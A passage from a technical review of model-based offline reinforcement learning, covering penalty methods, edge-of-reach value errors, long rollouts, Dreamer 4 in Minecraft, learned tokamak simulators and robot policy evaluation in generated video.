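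*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) stops the rollout instead. It divides combinations of state and action into known and unknown. An unknown combination sends the agent to an artificial state called HALT, where it stays forever and receives a large negative reward at every step. In the practical version that *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, a combination is unknown if the networks' predictions differ by more than a threshold. With a threshold of $30, the 40 per cent discount would lead to HALT, since the networks' predictions for it differ by up to $50. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stops the rollout more mildly, giving zero reward from then on.

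MOPO's softer penalty lets a policy cross a doubtful region for a few steps and come back if the gain is large enough, but MOReL doesn't allow this. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data and thorough optimisation, MOReL's possible loss depends on how soon the best real policy would enter a doubtful region. At a discount factor of 0.99, entering after 500 steps limits the loss to less than 1 per cent of the largest possible loss. If the best first action is missing from the log, the proof gives no useful limit. In their experiments, MOReL had the best score on 12 of 20 combinations of robot and log, compared with 5 for the strongest earlier method.

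### When a perfect model makes the policy worse

MOPO and MOReL both treat the model's errors as the cause of failure. If they are right, a better model should produce a better policy. Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics and leaving the rest of the procedure alone. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so every penalty becomes zero and all the penalty methods become the same algorithm. They compared this algorithm with MOBILE, a strong penalty method from 2023, and with their own correction, RAVL:

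| Robot and log | MOBILE, learned model | Same method, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
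| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

HalfCheetah held up fairly well, but on most Hopper and Walker2d logs the perfect model ruined the policy.

The cause is that rollouts stop after $k$ steps. Suppose rollouts last five steps, and the agent can reach some state X in five steps from a logged state but never in fewer. X then appears in the training data only as the final state of a rollout. The learner uses its estimate of X's value to update the value of the state before X, but it has no data on actions taken from X, so it never corrects that estimate. Sims and colleagues call X an edge-of-reach state.

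The neural network's initial estimate for X is arbitrary. Some such estimates are too high, and training moves the policy towards the highest ones it finds. At a discount factor of 0.99, about 95 per cent of an error at X carries back to the start of a five-step rollout. The same network estimates the values of X and its neighbours, so raising the neighbours' values can also raise the estimate for X, and the cycle repeats. A real ending would prevent this because no reward could follow it, whereas after an artificial cut-off the later reward has to be estimated.

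To isolate the effect, Sims and colleagues built a test in which a point moves on a plane. Its next position is its current position plus the chosen move, and the learner is given this exact rule. Episodes start in a central square and should last 30 steps, but the training rollouts stop after 10. The policy improved for about 25 passes of training. It then began to move toward places it had never tried, and after about 160 passes it was reaching edge-of-reach states. The value estimates grew without limit, and the final policy headed for an arbitrary spot at the edge regardless of the reward.

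Sims and colleagues then repeated the test, supplying the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up about 0.4 per cent of the states in training. This time the policy solved the task. The result is strong evidence for their explanation, since they changed neither the model nor the length of the rollouts.

Nobody has the correct values in a real problem, so RAVL uses an ensemble of value estimates, usually ten, and updates each towards the lowest:

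$$Q^n(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\min_{i=1,\dots,N}Q^i(s',\pi(s'))$$

The estimates nearly agree at well-trained states, so taking the lowest makes little difference there. But they vary widely at edge-of-reach states, and the lowest is unlikely to lead the policy toward those states. In the point test, RAVL worked as well as supplying the correct values.

The study attributes bad policies to how the learner estimates the value of what comes after each rollout, rather than to simulator errors, the usual explanation. On the D4RL logs, the procedure without a penalty produced value estimates above $10^{10}$. Simulator errors could explain this only if the predicted rewards were around $10^8$ per step, but they were between 2 and 5, almost the same as under the true dynamics.

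Penalties had worked partly by accident, because uncertainty tends to be higher far from the log, where edge-of-reach states also lie. On all three logs that Sims and colleagues checked, the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the spread of RAVL's value estimates was positive, though only 0.27 to 0.49. This accidental protection shrinks as developers improve the model.

Model exploitation does still occur. Ha and Schmidhuber's VizDoom agent exploited its simulator even though their training method scored whole episodes without estimating values. Sims and colleagues attribute their result partly to the accuracy of models on these benchmarks, and expect both problems to occur together elsewhere. In their experiments with camera images, RAVL did better when they also kept an uncertainty penalty.

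Developers can use the study to check for this fault without real trials. If no reward exceeds 10 and the discount factor is 0.99, no return can exceed 1,000, so a value estimate of a million means learning has failed.

### Long rollouts without a penalty

If short rollouts cause the trouble, longer ones should reduce it, because the value estimate at the end of an $H$-step rollout is weighted by $\gamma^H$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, that weight is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. But in long rollouts the learner relies on the model for hundreds of steps in a row.

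Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) make this work in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* with a method called NEUBAY. They train 100 models and use one for each rollout. They also rescale each network's internal signals at every step to keep the predicted states from reaching absurd values. A rollout stops early only if the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the log. On most tasks, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps.

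NEUBAY also gives the policy a memory so that it can adapt to what it finds. Suppose a log covers only one of two slot machines, which pays out half the time. A large penalty keeps the agent on that machine forever. An agent trained on many guesses about the other machine learns to try it briefly and then keep playing whichever pays better. This loses little if the other machine is worse and can gain a lot if it is better, but the advantage depends on quick feedback.

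Stricter limits on disagreement made the rollouts shorter and the policies worse. As Ni and colleagues tightened the limit, the average score on D4RL's running tasks fell from 80.1 to 69.6, then 45.1, then 22.5. The value estimates in the failed runs were far too high, as Sims and colleagues' account predicts.

Across 33 logs from four groups of tasks, NEUBAY set new records on seven, three of them by a statistically significant margin. But the best cautious method had a higher average in every group. The gap was small on D4RL's running tasks (83.6 against NEUBAY's 80.1) and large in mazes that a four-legged robot has to cross (64.9 against 28.8).

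Much of the difference comes from the log itself. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 logs of poor behaviour and 5 of 7 logs of decent behaviour that covered a moderate range of situations, but on only 3 of 15 logs of decent behaviour with narrow coverage. On the medium log for Hopper, it scored 54.2 without an uncertainty penalty and 105.8 with one. In the mazes, however, adding a penalty made it worse, so an uncertainty penalty is not the same as caution in general. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring penalties where safety matters most.

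### Predicting several actions at once

A simulator can also cover a long stretch of time with fewer predictions. The model in *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) takes ten actions together and predicts the state after the tenth. Simulating 100 steps then takes ten predictions instead of 100, so errors compound fewer times.

Their method, MAC, keeps the policy close to the actions in the log instead of using an uncertainty penalty. A second network learns to imitate the logged action sequences. The policy draws several sequences from this network (32 in the final tests) and picks the one with the highest estimated value. When Park and colleagues replaced this selection with a policy trained directly to raise the value estimate, success on a task with two cubes fell from 50 per cent to 2 per cent.

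MAC was tested on much harder tasks than D4RL's, with logs of 100 million steps. It succeeded 30 per cent of the time at arranging eight cubes with a robot arm and 99 per cent of the time on a large button puzzle. The best results without a model were 19 and 91 per cent, and earlier model-based methods scored between 0 and 1 per cent on both tasks. MAC failed the eight-cube task entirely when it used single actions instead of sequences, and overly long sequences also hurt its performance.

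In a giant maze that a humanoid robot has to walk through, MAC scored 0, while a method that learned the policy directly from the log, without a model, scored 82. Park and colleagues blame the abrupt changes in motion each time a foot hits the ground, which made the model's errors build up even over ten-step predictions.

### Sampling from several models

With too little data to identify one correct model, a learner can keep several and adjust how often it uses each. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, do this with ten models in a method called PSPO. The probability of using model $i$ is proportional to

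$$e^{-\beta F_i}$$

where $F_i$ is the average squared difference between the current value estimates and the values that model $i$ implies one step ahead. The setting $\beta$ determines how strongly the learner favours models with small differences. PSPO then generates data from the sampled models and improves the policy, with a deduction for departing from the behaviour in the log.

The weights depend on how closely each model matches the learner's own value estimates, not on a new comparison with reality. If those estimates are wrong, the weights could favour models that match the errors. Lin, Zhang and colleagues prove that an idealised version settles on a consistent set of weights, values and actions, but these could still be wrong.

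PSPO averaged 91.2 over 18 D4RL logs, against 88.2 for the strongest competitor, and scored highest on 13. Its simulated returns stayed above its real returns throughout training, so they overstate how well its policies perform. Removing its deduction for unfamiliar behaviour cut the score by 79 per cent on Walker2d's expert log, 68 per cent on Hopper's random log, and 5 to 24 per cent elsewhere.

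*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) still includes explicit caution. Its method uses only the models that predict the lowest values for an action, and gives the lowest the most weight. Developers can make it more or less cautious by changing how many models they keep.

PSPO's average isn't directly comparable with NEUBAY's, because it includes six easier or more complete logs. On the twelve logs that both studies used, the averages are much closer:

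| Method | Year | Main safeguard | Average over twelve logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 2020 | Penalty on model uncertainty | 70.3 |
| MOBILE | 2023 | Penalty on disagreement about values | 80.0 |
| RAVL | 2024 | Lowest of several value estimates | 77.3 |
| VIPO | 2025 | Penalty on inconsistent value estimates | 83.6 |
| NEUBAY | 2026 | Long rollouts and many models | 80.1 |
| PSPO | 2026 | Weighted models and a pull towards logged behaviour | 84.0 |

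The scores come from different papers, so gaps of a point or two mean little. PSPO and VIPO score almost the same, so it is hard to argue that dropping penalties is better in general.

### What a little real experience adds

Better algorithms still can't correct a model's errors in situations where the log has no data. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, measured how much this hurts performance. For each of 31 tasks, they trained two agents using DreamerV3, the predecessor of the Dreamer 4 agent that later learned Minecraft from recordings. One agent acted in the environment and learned from the results. The other learned only from the first agent's complete log.

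The second agent often did worse, even though it had all the same data from the start. In a simple maze, the acting agent ended up following a route whose positions typically appeared 650 times in the log. The second agent's policy wandered through positions that typically appeared about 55 times, and it never reached the goal. The acting agent had acted on its own errors and collected data about the results. The second agent made different errors, which the log did not test in this way.

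Adding exploratory behaviour to the log helped, but expert demonstrations alone were not enough. A small amount of real interaction also restored performance. The version that chose when to collect more data used real steps equal to about 6 per cent of the log, or 60,000 for a log of a million steps. A company with many subscribers might collect that many outcomes in one 90-day trial, though not step by step as the agent did.

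### Choosing settings without real scores

Although the logs are fixed, the benchmark scores also depend on feedback from the true environment. Ni and colleagues tune two settings separately for each log, using the finished policy's score in that environment, and report the best result. They say that this is common practice and that the methods they compare against do the same.

A user with slow outcomes can't copy this. Sims and colleagues considered four settings for RAVL, with 24 possible combinations. Testing each combination for 90 days would take the discount company almost six years, or require 24 separate groups of subscribers at once. The company could score the combinations in the simulator instead, but the settings are supposed to guard against that same simulator's errors.

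The right penalty nearly doubled NEUBAY's score on Hopper's medium log, but the largest penalty cut its average on D4RL's running tasks from 80.1 to 57.4. A user cannot tell directly from a log whether a penalty will help or hurt.

Using the same settings everywhere reduces the problem, and MAC and PSPO both do this for some of their main settings. But PSPO's developers chose $\beta=1$ partly by comparing real scores on the benchmark, so it may not work as well on a different kind of task. Ni and colleagues leave choosing settings without real tests to future work, and suggest using the learned models to do it. In the meantime, they advise watching for inflated value estimates. This can expose a policy whose training has collapsed, but the company can't use it to determine which of two plausible policies will keep more subscribers.

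## Minecraft and fusion: from recorded data to a real run

Some developers have gone beyond benchmarks like D4RL. They trained a policy in a model learned from recorded data, then ran it in the environment that produced the data. The best-documented cases are Minecraft and a fusion machine.

### Dreamer 4: learning Minecraft from recordings

Minecraft players dig up blocks and build with them in a randomly generated world. To get a diamond, a player has to cut wood, make a wooden pickaxe, dig stone with it, make a stone pickaxe, dig and smelt iron ore, make an iron pickaxe and then find a diamond underground. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions at 20 per second.

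In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to do this without letting it play the game. They used 2,541 hours of recorded play by contractors, which OpenAI had collected for an earlier agent. The recordings include the screen, the player's actions and events such as crafting an item.

The first component, a tokenizer, compresses each video frame from about 690,000 colour values to 8,192 numbers, from which it can redraw the picture. The second, a dynamics model, predicts the next frame's numbers from the last 9.6 seconds of frames and actions. It does this by refining random noise in four passes, where typical models of this kind need 64 or more. It can therefore generate 21 frames per second on one graphics processor, slightly faster than the game runs.

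To limit compounding errors, the model predicts the finished frame instead of the change that turns noise into a frame. It also adds a little noise to its own past frames so small flaws in them matter less.

The third component predicts rewards. Hafner and colleagues used the recorded events to mark when players completed each of 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a furnace. They then trained the network to take a given task and predict the player's next actions and whether a reward follows. The action predictions serve as a first policy, which imitates the contractors.

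Finally, the policy is trained on simulated play. Each rollout starts from a recorded moment. The policy acts, the dynamics model generates the frames that follow, and the reward predictor scores them. Training then makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. There is no uncertainty penalty, but another penalty keeps the policy close to the one that imitates the contractors.

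Half of the training clips showed players completing a task, and the policy learned to imitate those. The other half were a uniform sample of all play. The dynamics model learned only from this second half, because the successful clips could have made its predictions too optimistic.

During the test, the agent gets its tasks one at a time from a hand-written list of 25 steps, beginning with ten logs and 20 planks, so it doesn't work out the route to a diamond itself. Its discount factor is 0.997 per frame, which means a reward one minute away counts for less than 3 per cent of an immediate one.

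### How far the agent got

Hafner and colleagues ran each agent in the real game for 1,000 episodes of up to an hour, starting in random worlds with nothing in the inventory. The table gives the percentage of episodes that reached each milestone:

| Milestone | OpenAI's VPT | Imitation alone | Imitation, starting from the world model | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 97.3 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
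| Planks | 65.3 | 95.7 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Stick | 52.6 | 95.0 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Crafting table | 4.7 | 93.5 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0 | 86.5 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Cobblestone | 6.9 | 83.9 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 53.8 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 0.1 | 26.5 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 0.0 | 16.2 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 4.3 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.6 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
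| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to get diamonds in Minecraft without practising in the game, but it did so in only 7 of 1,000 episodes. With so few successes, its true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.4 per cent.

OpenAI's earlier agent, VPT, imitated 270,000 hours of web video after another model had inferred the players' actions. It used about 100 times as much data as Dreamer 4 and never made a pickaxe. But VPT had no list of steps to follow, so it is fairer to compare it with an agent that imitated the contractors without the list. That agent made a stone pickaxe in 8.8 per cent of episodes, so simulated practice can't explain the whole gap between VPT and Dreamer 4.

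The last two columns show the effect of the practice. It made no real difference up to the stone pickaxe, but it raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9 to 29.0 per cent and cut the average time to make one from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. The larger gain, from 0.6 to 16.9 per cent, came from training the network to predict video before it learned to imitate, so the world model helped even when nobody used it as a simulator. The list mattered even more, since without it the agent in the fourth column made an iron pickaxe in 0.1 per cent of episodes.

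Only about one in 40 episodes with an iron pickaxe produced a diamond. The experiment doesn't show why, but the model's short memory is one plausible reason. A search for diamonds can take minutes, and the model keeps no record of anything that left the screen more than 9.6 seconds ago. Items in its predicted inventory are also sometimes unclear or change over time. Hafner and colleagues call the model far from a full clone of the game.

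A person tested the model directly by playing inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. That earlier model tended to fill in large structures after the player had placed a few blocks.

Other tests measured only the quality of the generated video, not how well a policy trained in each version of the model would play. In one, the model had all 2,541 hours of video but the players' actions for only 100 of them. It still got 85 or 100 per cent of the benefit of having every action, depending on the measure. This matters for developers whose records show outcomes but not the actions people took. In another test, a series of design changes cut a standard measure of the difference between generated and real video from 306 to 57.

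Agents that can use the live game have since gone much further. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026), agents that wrote programs to play the game beat it in about 27 hours. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) describes an agent that made an iron pickaxe in 8.6 per cent of episodes after about 10 million steps in the game. Its episodes ended after 30 minutes or at the first death, so this figure isn't comparable with Dreamer 4's 29 per cent. Getting diamonds is still a useful test of learning from a fixed log, but it is no longer the most that AI can do in Minecraft.

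### HL-3: a tokamak simulator learned from old shots

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields, with the aim of producing energy from nuclear fusion. An experiment, called a shot, lasts seconds or less on many machines, so results arrive quickly. But research groups have to share a limited number of shots. Poor control can also cause a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma that can damage the machine.

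Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak*, trained a controller for HL-3, a fusion machine in China. Every millisecond, the controller sets the voltages of 17 magnetic coils to keep seven quantities on target: the electric current in the plasma, the horizontal and vertical position of the plasma's centre, and four measures of its width and shape. HL-3's standard controller regulates only the current and the position.

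The log came from 832 successful shots under the standard controller between 2022 and 2024, with about 31 minutes of plasma in total. A neural network learned to use the last 30 milliseconds of measurements and voltages to predict the plasma's current, position and shape, as well as the coil currents, one millisecond later. To simulate 400 milliseconds, it has to make 400 predictions in a row, each based on earlier ones.

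Wu and colleagues limited the resulting drift with a method called scheduled sampling. In ordinary training, the network always receives real measurements, so it never learns to handle its own errors. The team gradually replaced these measurements with the network's predictions over 300 passes through the data, until it ran entirely on its own output. They also combined five networks and made some smaller changes. Together, these steps reduced the average prediction error by at least 58.8 per cent for every type of quantity.

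Training a policy in this simulator took 22 minutes on a consumer graphics card, while training in a physics-based simulator can take hours. Speed matters because ITER, the large international tokamak, is expected to be able to start a new shot after as little as 30 minutes. The policy had to reproduce half a second of one earlier shot. In simulation, it kept the current within 0.85 per cent of the target on average, and the plasma's centre within a centimetre.

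### The real shots

Wu and colleagues then ran the policy on HL-3 without further training. The standard controller started each shot and handed over to the policy after 1.6 seconds. In the first campaign the policy controlled three shots for 100 milliseconds each. For one shot, the team lowered both targets for triangularity, a measure of how D-shaped the plasma is, by 0.2. The policy had never trained on the new targets, but it came close to both within about 50 milliseconds.

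Disruptions often followed once the standard controller took over again. Wu and colleagues blame that controller and a vertical-position system that was still under development. When that system was ready, about 6,000 shots later, they tried the same policy again. The policy controlled three shots for 100, 260 and 400 milliseconds, and none ended in a disruption. It tracked the plasma's shape well, but the position stayed off target, with a precision similar to the standard controller's.

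After two of the shots, the researchers fed the voltages that the policy had used into the simulator, starting from the handover. The simulated plasma followed the same trends as the real one. This is a better check than predicting old shots, because the voltages came from the new policy.

In a separate test, a version of the simulator trained on shots with currents of 300 to 600 kiloamperes mispredicted the current of a 700-kiloampere shot by 153 kiloamperes. Adding two to four shots at 700 kiloamperes to the training data reduced the error by about 90 per cent.

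### When better forecasts don't give better control

Later work on other machines has had mixed results. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (Bao, Sonker and colleagues, 2026) describes an ensemble of 25 models trained on about 18,000 shots from DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. The paper reports that policies trained in this ensemble have worked on the real machine. However, its benchmark compares methods only inside the ensemble, so it can't show which method would control DIII-D best.

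In *From Forecasting to Feedback* (2026), Shi, Ding and colleagues show an earlier shot in which the plasma drifted after a learned controller took over. To study the problem, they used a physics-based solver as a stand-in for the real machine. They generated four datasets, fitted a simulator to each, trained a policy in each simulator and tested every policy in the solver under six conditions.

A less accurate simulator produced a more durable policy than the most accurate one did. The most accurate simulator had a prediction error of 0.38, and its policy lasted for 90.5 per cent of the test on average and 43.2 per cent in the worst condition. A simulator with an error of 0.71 produced a policy that lasted for 99.0 per cent on average and 94.2 per cent in the worst condition. Both policies completed five of the six conditions, so counting successes alone would not have shown the difference.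 Shi and colleagues trained only one policy of each kind, so the ranking could change if the training were repeated, but the result fits the pattern of objective mismatch, in which better predictions don't lead to better policies.

More data didn't always help either. With the narrowest kind of data, ten times as many simulated shots cut the error on familiar conditions from 0.35 to 0.14, but the error on unfamiliar ones rose from 0.96 to 1.06.

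A tokamak's behaviour also changes over time. *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks* (2025) points out that there are usually too few experiments to keep a learned model reliably up to date.

### A controller trained on equations

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained controllers for DIII-D in a simulator that solves equations for the plasma's magnetic balance and heat flow. They needed past shots mainly for realistic starting points, and 5 to 14 were enough for each controller. Training took up to 24 hours on a cluster with 512 processor threads, compared with 22 minutes on one graphics card for HL-3.

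In one early test, the controller held the plasma for three seconds, although no training episode had lasted longer than one second. It kept the plasma's centre in place, but the outer edge moved much closer to the wall. The real shot had more heating than the shot used as a reference for training. Errors in the plasma's shape also grew as its pressure rose.

Because the simulator consisted of equations, Subbotin and colleagues could connect this to a specific simplification. The simulated plasma had no external heating and cooled during every episode. To train a second set of controllers, they held the temperature and density steady within each episode and varied them widely between episodes. With these controllers, changes in heating had no visible effect on the position of the plasma's centre, and the shape stayed within about 1.5 centimetres of its target. The new controllers also trained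 on more starting points, so the new treatment of temperature and density may not explain all of the improvement. One remaining error was that the X-point, where the plasma's magnetic boundary crosses itself, was typically about 4 centimetres too high or too low. They attribute this to the electric current near the plasma's edge, which they hadn't controlled in training.

Physics-based simulators also have limits. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) took a controller trained in such a simulator and used it in more than ten real shots. It was about as accurate as the standard controller, typically to within 1 to 5 millimetres, and used less voltage. In one shot, though, its control visibly worsened when the start of the plasma current's ramp-down changed how the plasma responded.

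### A soft robot arm

Simulators can also combine equations with learning. Kaundinya, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Soft Robotics*, worked with a 30-centimetre silicone arm that bends when air inflates its chambers. Soft robots are hard to simulate from first principles and wear out under constant trial and error.

The researchers recorded the arm for 2.2 hours as it responded to 400 different settings. Theory suggested that the motion of such an arm depends on only a few variables after a brief transient, so they fitted a small set of polynomial equations with 6,924 parameters. Fitting the equations took five minutes, and training a policy in the resulting model took three hours. They estimate that the same training on the arm itself would have taken three years.

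For comparison, Kaundinya and colleagues also trained policies in two neural networks with millions of parameters, fitted to the same amount of data as the small model. All three policies converged in their own simulators. On the real arm, each had to trace a figure eight and squares at three speeds, ten times per target. The policy from the small model had 40 per cent lower error than the better of the other two, which tended to oscillate. They attribute the difference to the small dataset. However, the small model's theory assumes that the target moves slowly compared with the arm's natural motion, and its errors grew slightly on the faster squares.

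### What a successful run leaves unknown

A real run is direct evidence about the policy, but only under the conditions tested. HL-3's second campaign had three shots without a disruption, which would happen about 5 per cent of the time even if 63 per cent of such shots ended in one. The policy never controlled the start of a shot or ran for longer than 400 milliseconds.

A real run is weaker evidence about the simulator, because a policy that gets frequent feedback can succeed even if the simulator's long-range predictions are poor. The HL-3 policy received new measurements every millisecond and could correct an error before it grew. In one shot, Wu and colleagues froze the voltages for 30 milliseconds after the policy's period of control, and the plasma began to oscillate.

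Replaying a shot in the simulator tests the simulator more directly, but only along the path the plasma took. The HL-3 simulator learned from successful shots, so agreement on another successful shot doesn't show that it can predict a disruption. Agreement also doesn't show whether the simulator ranked the other policies correctly. If it gave a better policy a low score during training, nobody ran that policy on the machine, so the results don't reveal the mistake.

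## Robots: testing and training in generated video

Robotics researchers can check a simulator's ranking of policies more easily than the HL-3 team could, because a robot-arm trial takes seconds or minutes and doesn't need a shared machine. Several groups have run the same policies in a learned simulator and on real robots, then compared the scores.

Recent robot policies accept written instructions and should work with unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar rooms, so testing them thoroughly takes many trials. In a real room, someone has to set out the objects before each trial and put them back afterwards. A physics engine removes that chore, but its builders have to model every object, and cloth and liquids are hard to model well. A video model can start from a photograph instead of hand-built models of the objects.

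### How a policy acts inside a video

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a policy can put a banana in a bowl. The developer photographs the table through the robot's cameras and gives the policy the pictures and the instruction. The policy outputs a short burst of movements, perhaps one second long. The video model uses the pictures and movements to generate the frames that the cameras would record if the robot made those movements. The policy then receives the latest generated frames in place of real camera images and outputs the next burst.

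After some seconds of this, a person or a vision-language model (one that handles both images and text) judges from the video whether the banana ended up in the bowl. The policy's simulated success rate is the share of videos in which it succeeds.

An ordinary video generator can't predict the results of a robot's movements because it doesn't take those movements as input. Researchers therefore train it further on video paired with the movements that produced it. Many robots have several cameras, often including one on each wrist. If the model generated each view separately, the same banana could be in the gripper in one view and on the table in another. A common solution is to tile the views into a single picture and generate them together.

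### Google DeepMind's test on real robots

In December 2025, a Google DeepMind team published a large comparison of this kind, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025). The team took Veo 2, which generates video from text, and trained it further on robot recordings. Their robot has two arms and four cameras. They tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. The tests covered 80 combinations of scene and instruction, including instructions with typing errors and instructions in a different language. Each episode lasted eight seconds, and people marked it as a success or failure. The study included more than 1,600 real trials.

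The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately. Its success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were lower.

To measure ranking errors, the team used the mean maximum rank violation:

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\,v_{ij}$$

Here $n$ is the number of policies. If the simulator ranks policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order, $v_{ij}$ is the difference between their real success rates; otherwise it is zero. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 82, 80 and 50 per cent. If the simulator swaps the top two, the MMRV is (0.02 + 0.02 + 0)/3, or about 0.013. If it swaps the bottom two, the MMRV is 0.2. The measure counts the same reversals that make a simulator exploitable, and gives more weight to those between policies whose real success rates differ more.

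Choromanski and colleagues then used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy or a new object for the robot to handle to the overhead photograph of each scene. Another version of Veo generated the other three camera views. They also recreated each edited scene as closely as they could on a real table and ran five of the policies there.

For the strongest policy, the simulator predicted that soft toys would hurt performance the least, a new background more, and a new object the most. Results from the real trials largely matched this ranking, with an MMRV of 0.06. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely points lie along a straight line (1 means exactly), was 0.86. The correlation comes from a handful of conditions, so it is fairly weak evidence by itself.

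The videos also showed why the policy failed. When asked to put an unfamiliar pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana. Seeing this error is more useful to a developer than knowing only that the score was low, because the developer could respond by collecting more recordings with unusual objects.

The team also used the simulator to look for behaviour that would be dangerous to provoke in reality. In one generated scene, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" while a person's hand was near the block, and the gripper touched the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The team repeated these scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved the same way. These checks confirm that the simulator can find real dangers, but they can't show how many it misses, because the team staged only dangers that had already appeared in a video.

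Some of the generated videos were plainly wrong. In one, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another object. Contact with small objects remains difficult to simulate, and eight-second videos are too short for many household tasks.

### Rebuilding a leaderboard with an automatic judge

In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) replaced the human judges as well, with the vision-language model GPT-4o. They trained a video model on DROID, a large public collection of real robot-arm recordings, and took starting images from RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real trials with the same type of robot setup. Eight published policies then acted inside the generated video for 30 seconds at a time. Over 4,186 rollouts, the policies' scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with the real leaderboard.

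The whole exercise took about 100 hours on one H100, a graphics processor common in data centres. That is 86 seconds per rollout, so a single processor is slower than a robot making the same movements. Simulation saves time because many rollouts can run at once and nobody has to reset the table. With 100 processors, the developers could finish in about an hour.

Jeon and colleagues give the instruction to the policy but not to the video model. A video model that received "put the banana in the bowl" could show the banana going into the bowl whatever the arm did. They also calculate the arm's position by adding up the policy's commands, instead of inferring it with the video model. This calculation assumes that the arm always moves as commanded, so it would be wrong if the arm hit the table and stopped.

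The judge scores each rollout from 0 to 5. A success gets 5, and a robot that approaches the right object without touching it gets 2. If the video breaks down as the robot touches the object, for instance because the object vanishes, the robot gets 3. It can get 4 if the breakdown comes later. This is meant to give a policy credit for what it did before the simulator failed.

The choice of judge and scale affected the Pearson correlation with the leaderboard:

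| Scoring method | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 points | 0.989 | 0.944 |
| Success or failure only | 0.901 | 0.876 |

Jeon and colleagues normally let the judge use the wrist camera only to spot faults in the video. When they also let it judge success from that view, which moves quickly and contains more errors, the rank correlation fell from 0.970 to 0.862. If developers try several scoring methods and keep the one that agrees best with a known leaderboard, the optimizer's curse also applies to that choice, and agreement will probably be lower on new policies.

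They also edited the starting pictures to show places such as a spacecraft, a mine and an operating room. The simulated scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard, so the edited scenery barely changed the simulated ranking. But the leaderboard comes from RoboArena's ordinary scenes, and nobody ran these policies in a mine. The ranking could be wrong in a real mine, where dust or poor light might hurt one policy more than another.

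### Why a correlation of 0.99 may not help

A high correlation is easiest to get when the policies are very different. Suppose each simulated score equals the real success rate plus an independent error. The expected correlation is then roughly

$$r=\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the real success rates among the policies tested, and $e$ is the standard deviation of the simulator's errors. With errors of 3 percentage points, the same simulator gets very different correlations depending on which policies the developers choose:

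| Spread of real success rates ($s$) | Correlation ($r$) |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.99 |
| 10 points | 0.96 |
| 5 points | 0.86 |
| 3 points | 0.71 |
| 1 point | 0.32 |

Developers often need to compare policies that perform similarly, such as this week's version and last week's. This simulator ranks two policies in the wrong order about 32 per cent of the time if they really differ by 2 points, and about 1 per cent of the time if they differ by 10. A correlation of 0.99 over eight assorted policies therefore shows that the simulator can separate good policies from bad ones, which is useful early in a project but much less useful near the end.

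With only eight policies, the correlations are uncertain. By a standard approximation, a measured correlation of 0.876 is compatible with a true value from about 0.45 to 0.98, and a measured correlation of 0.989 is compatible with one from about 0.94 to nearly 1.

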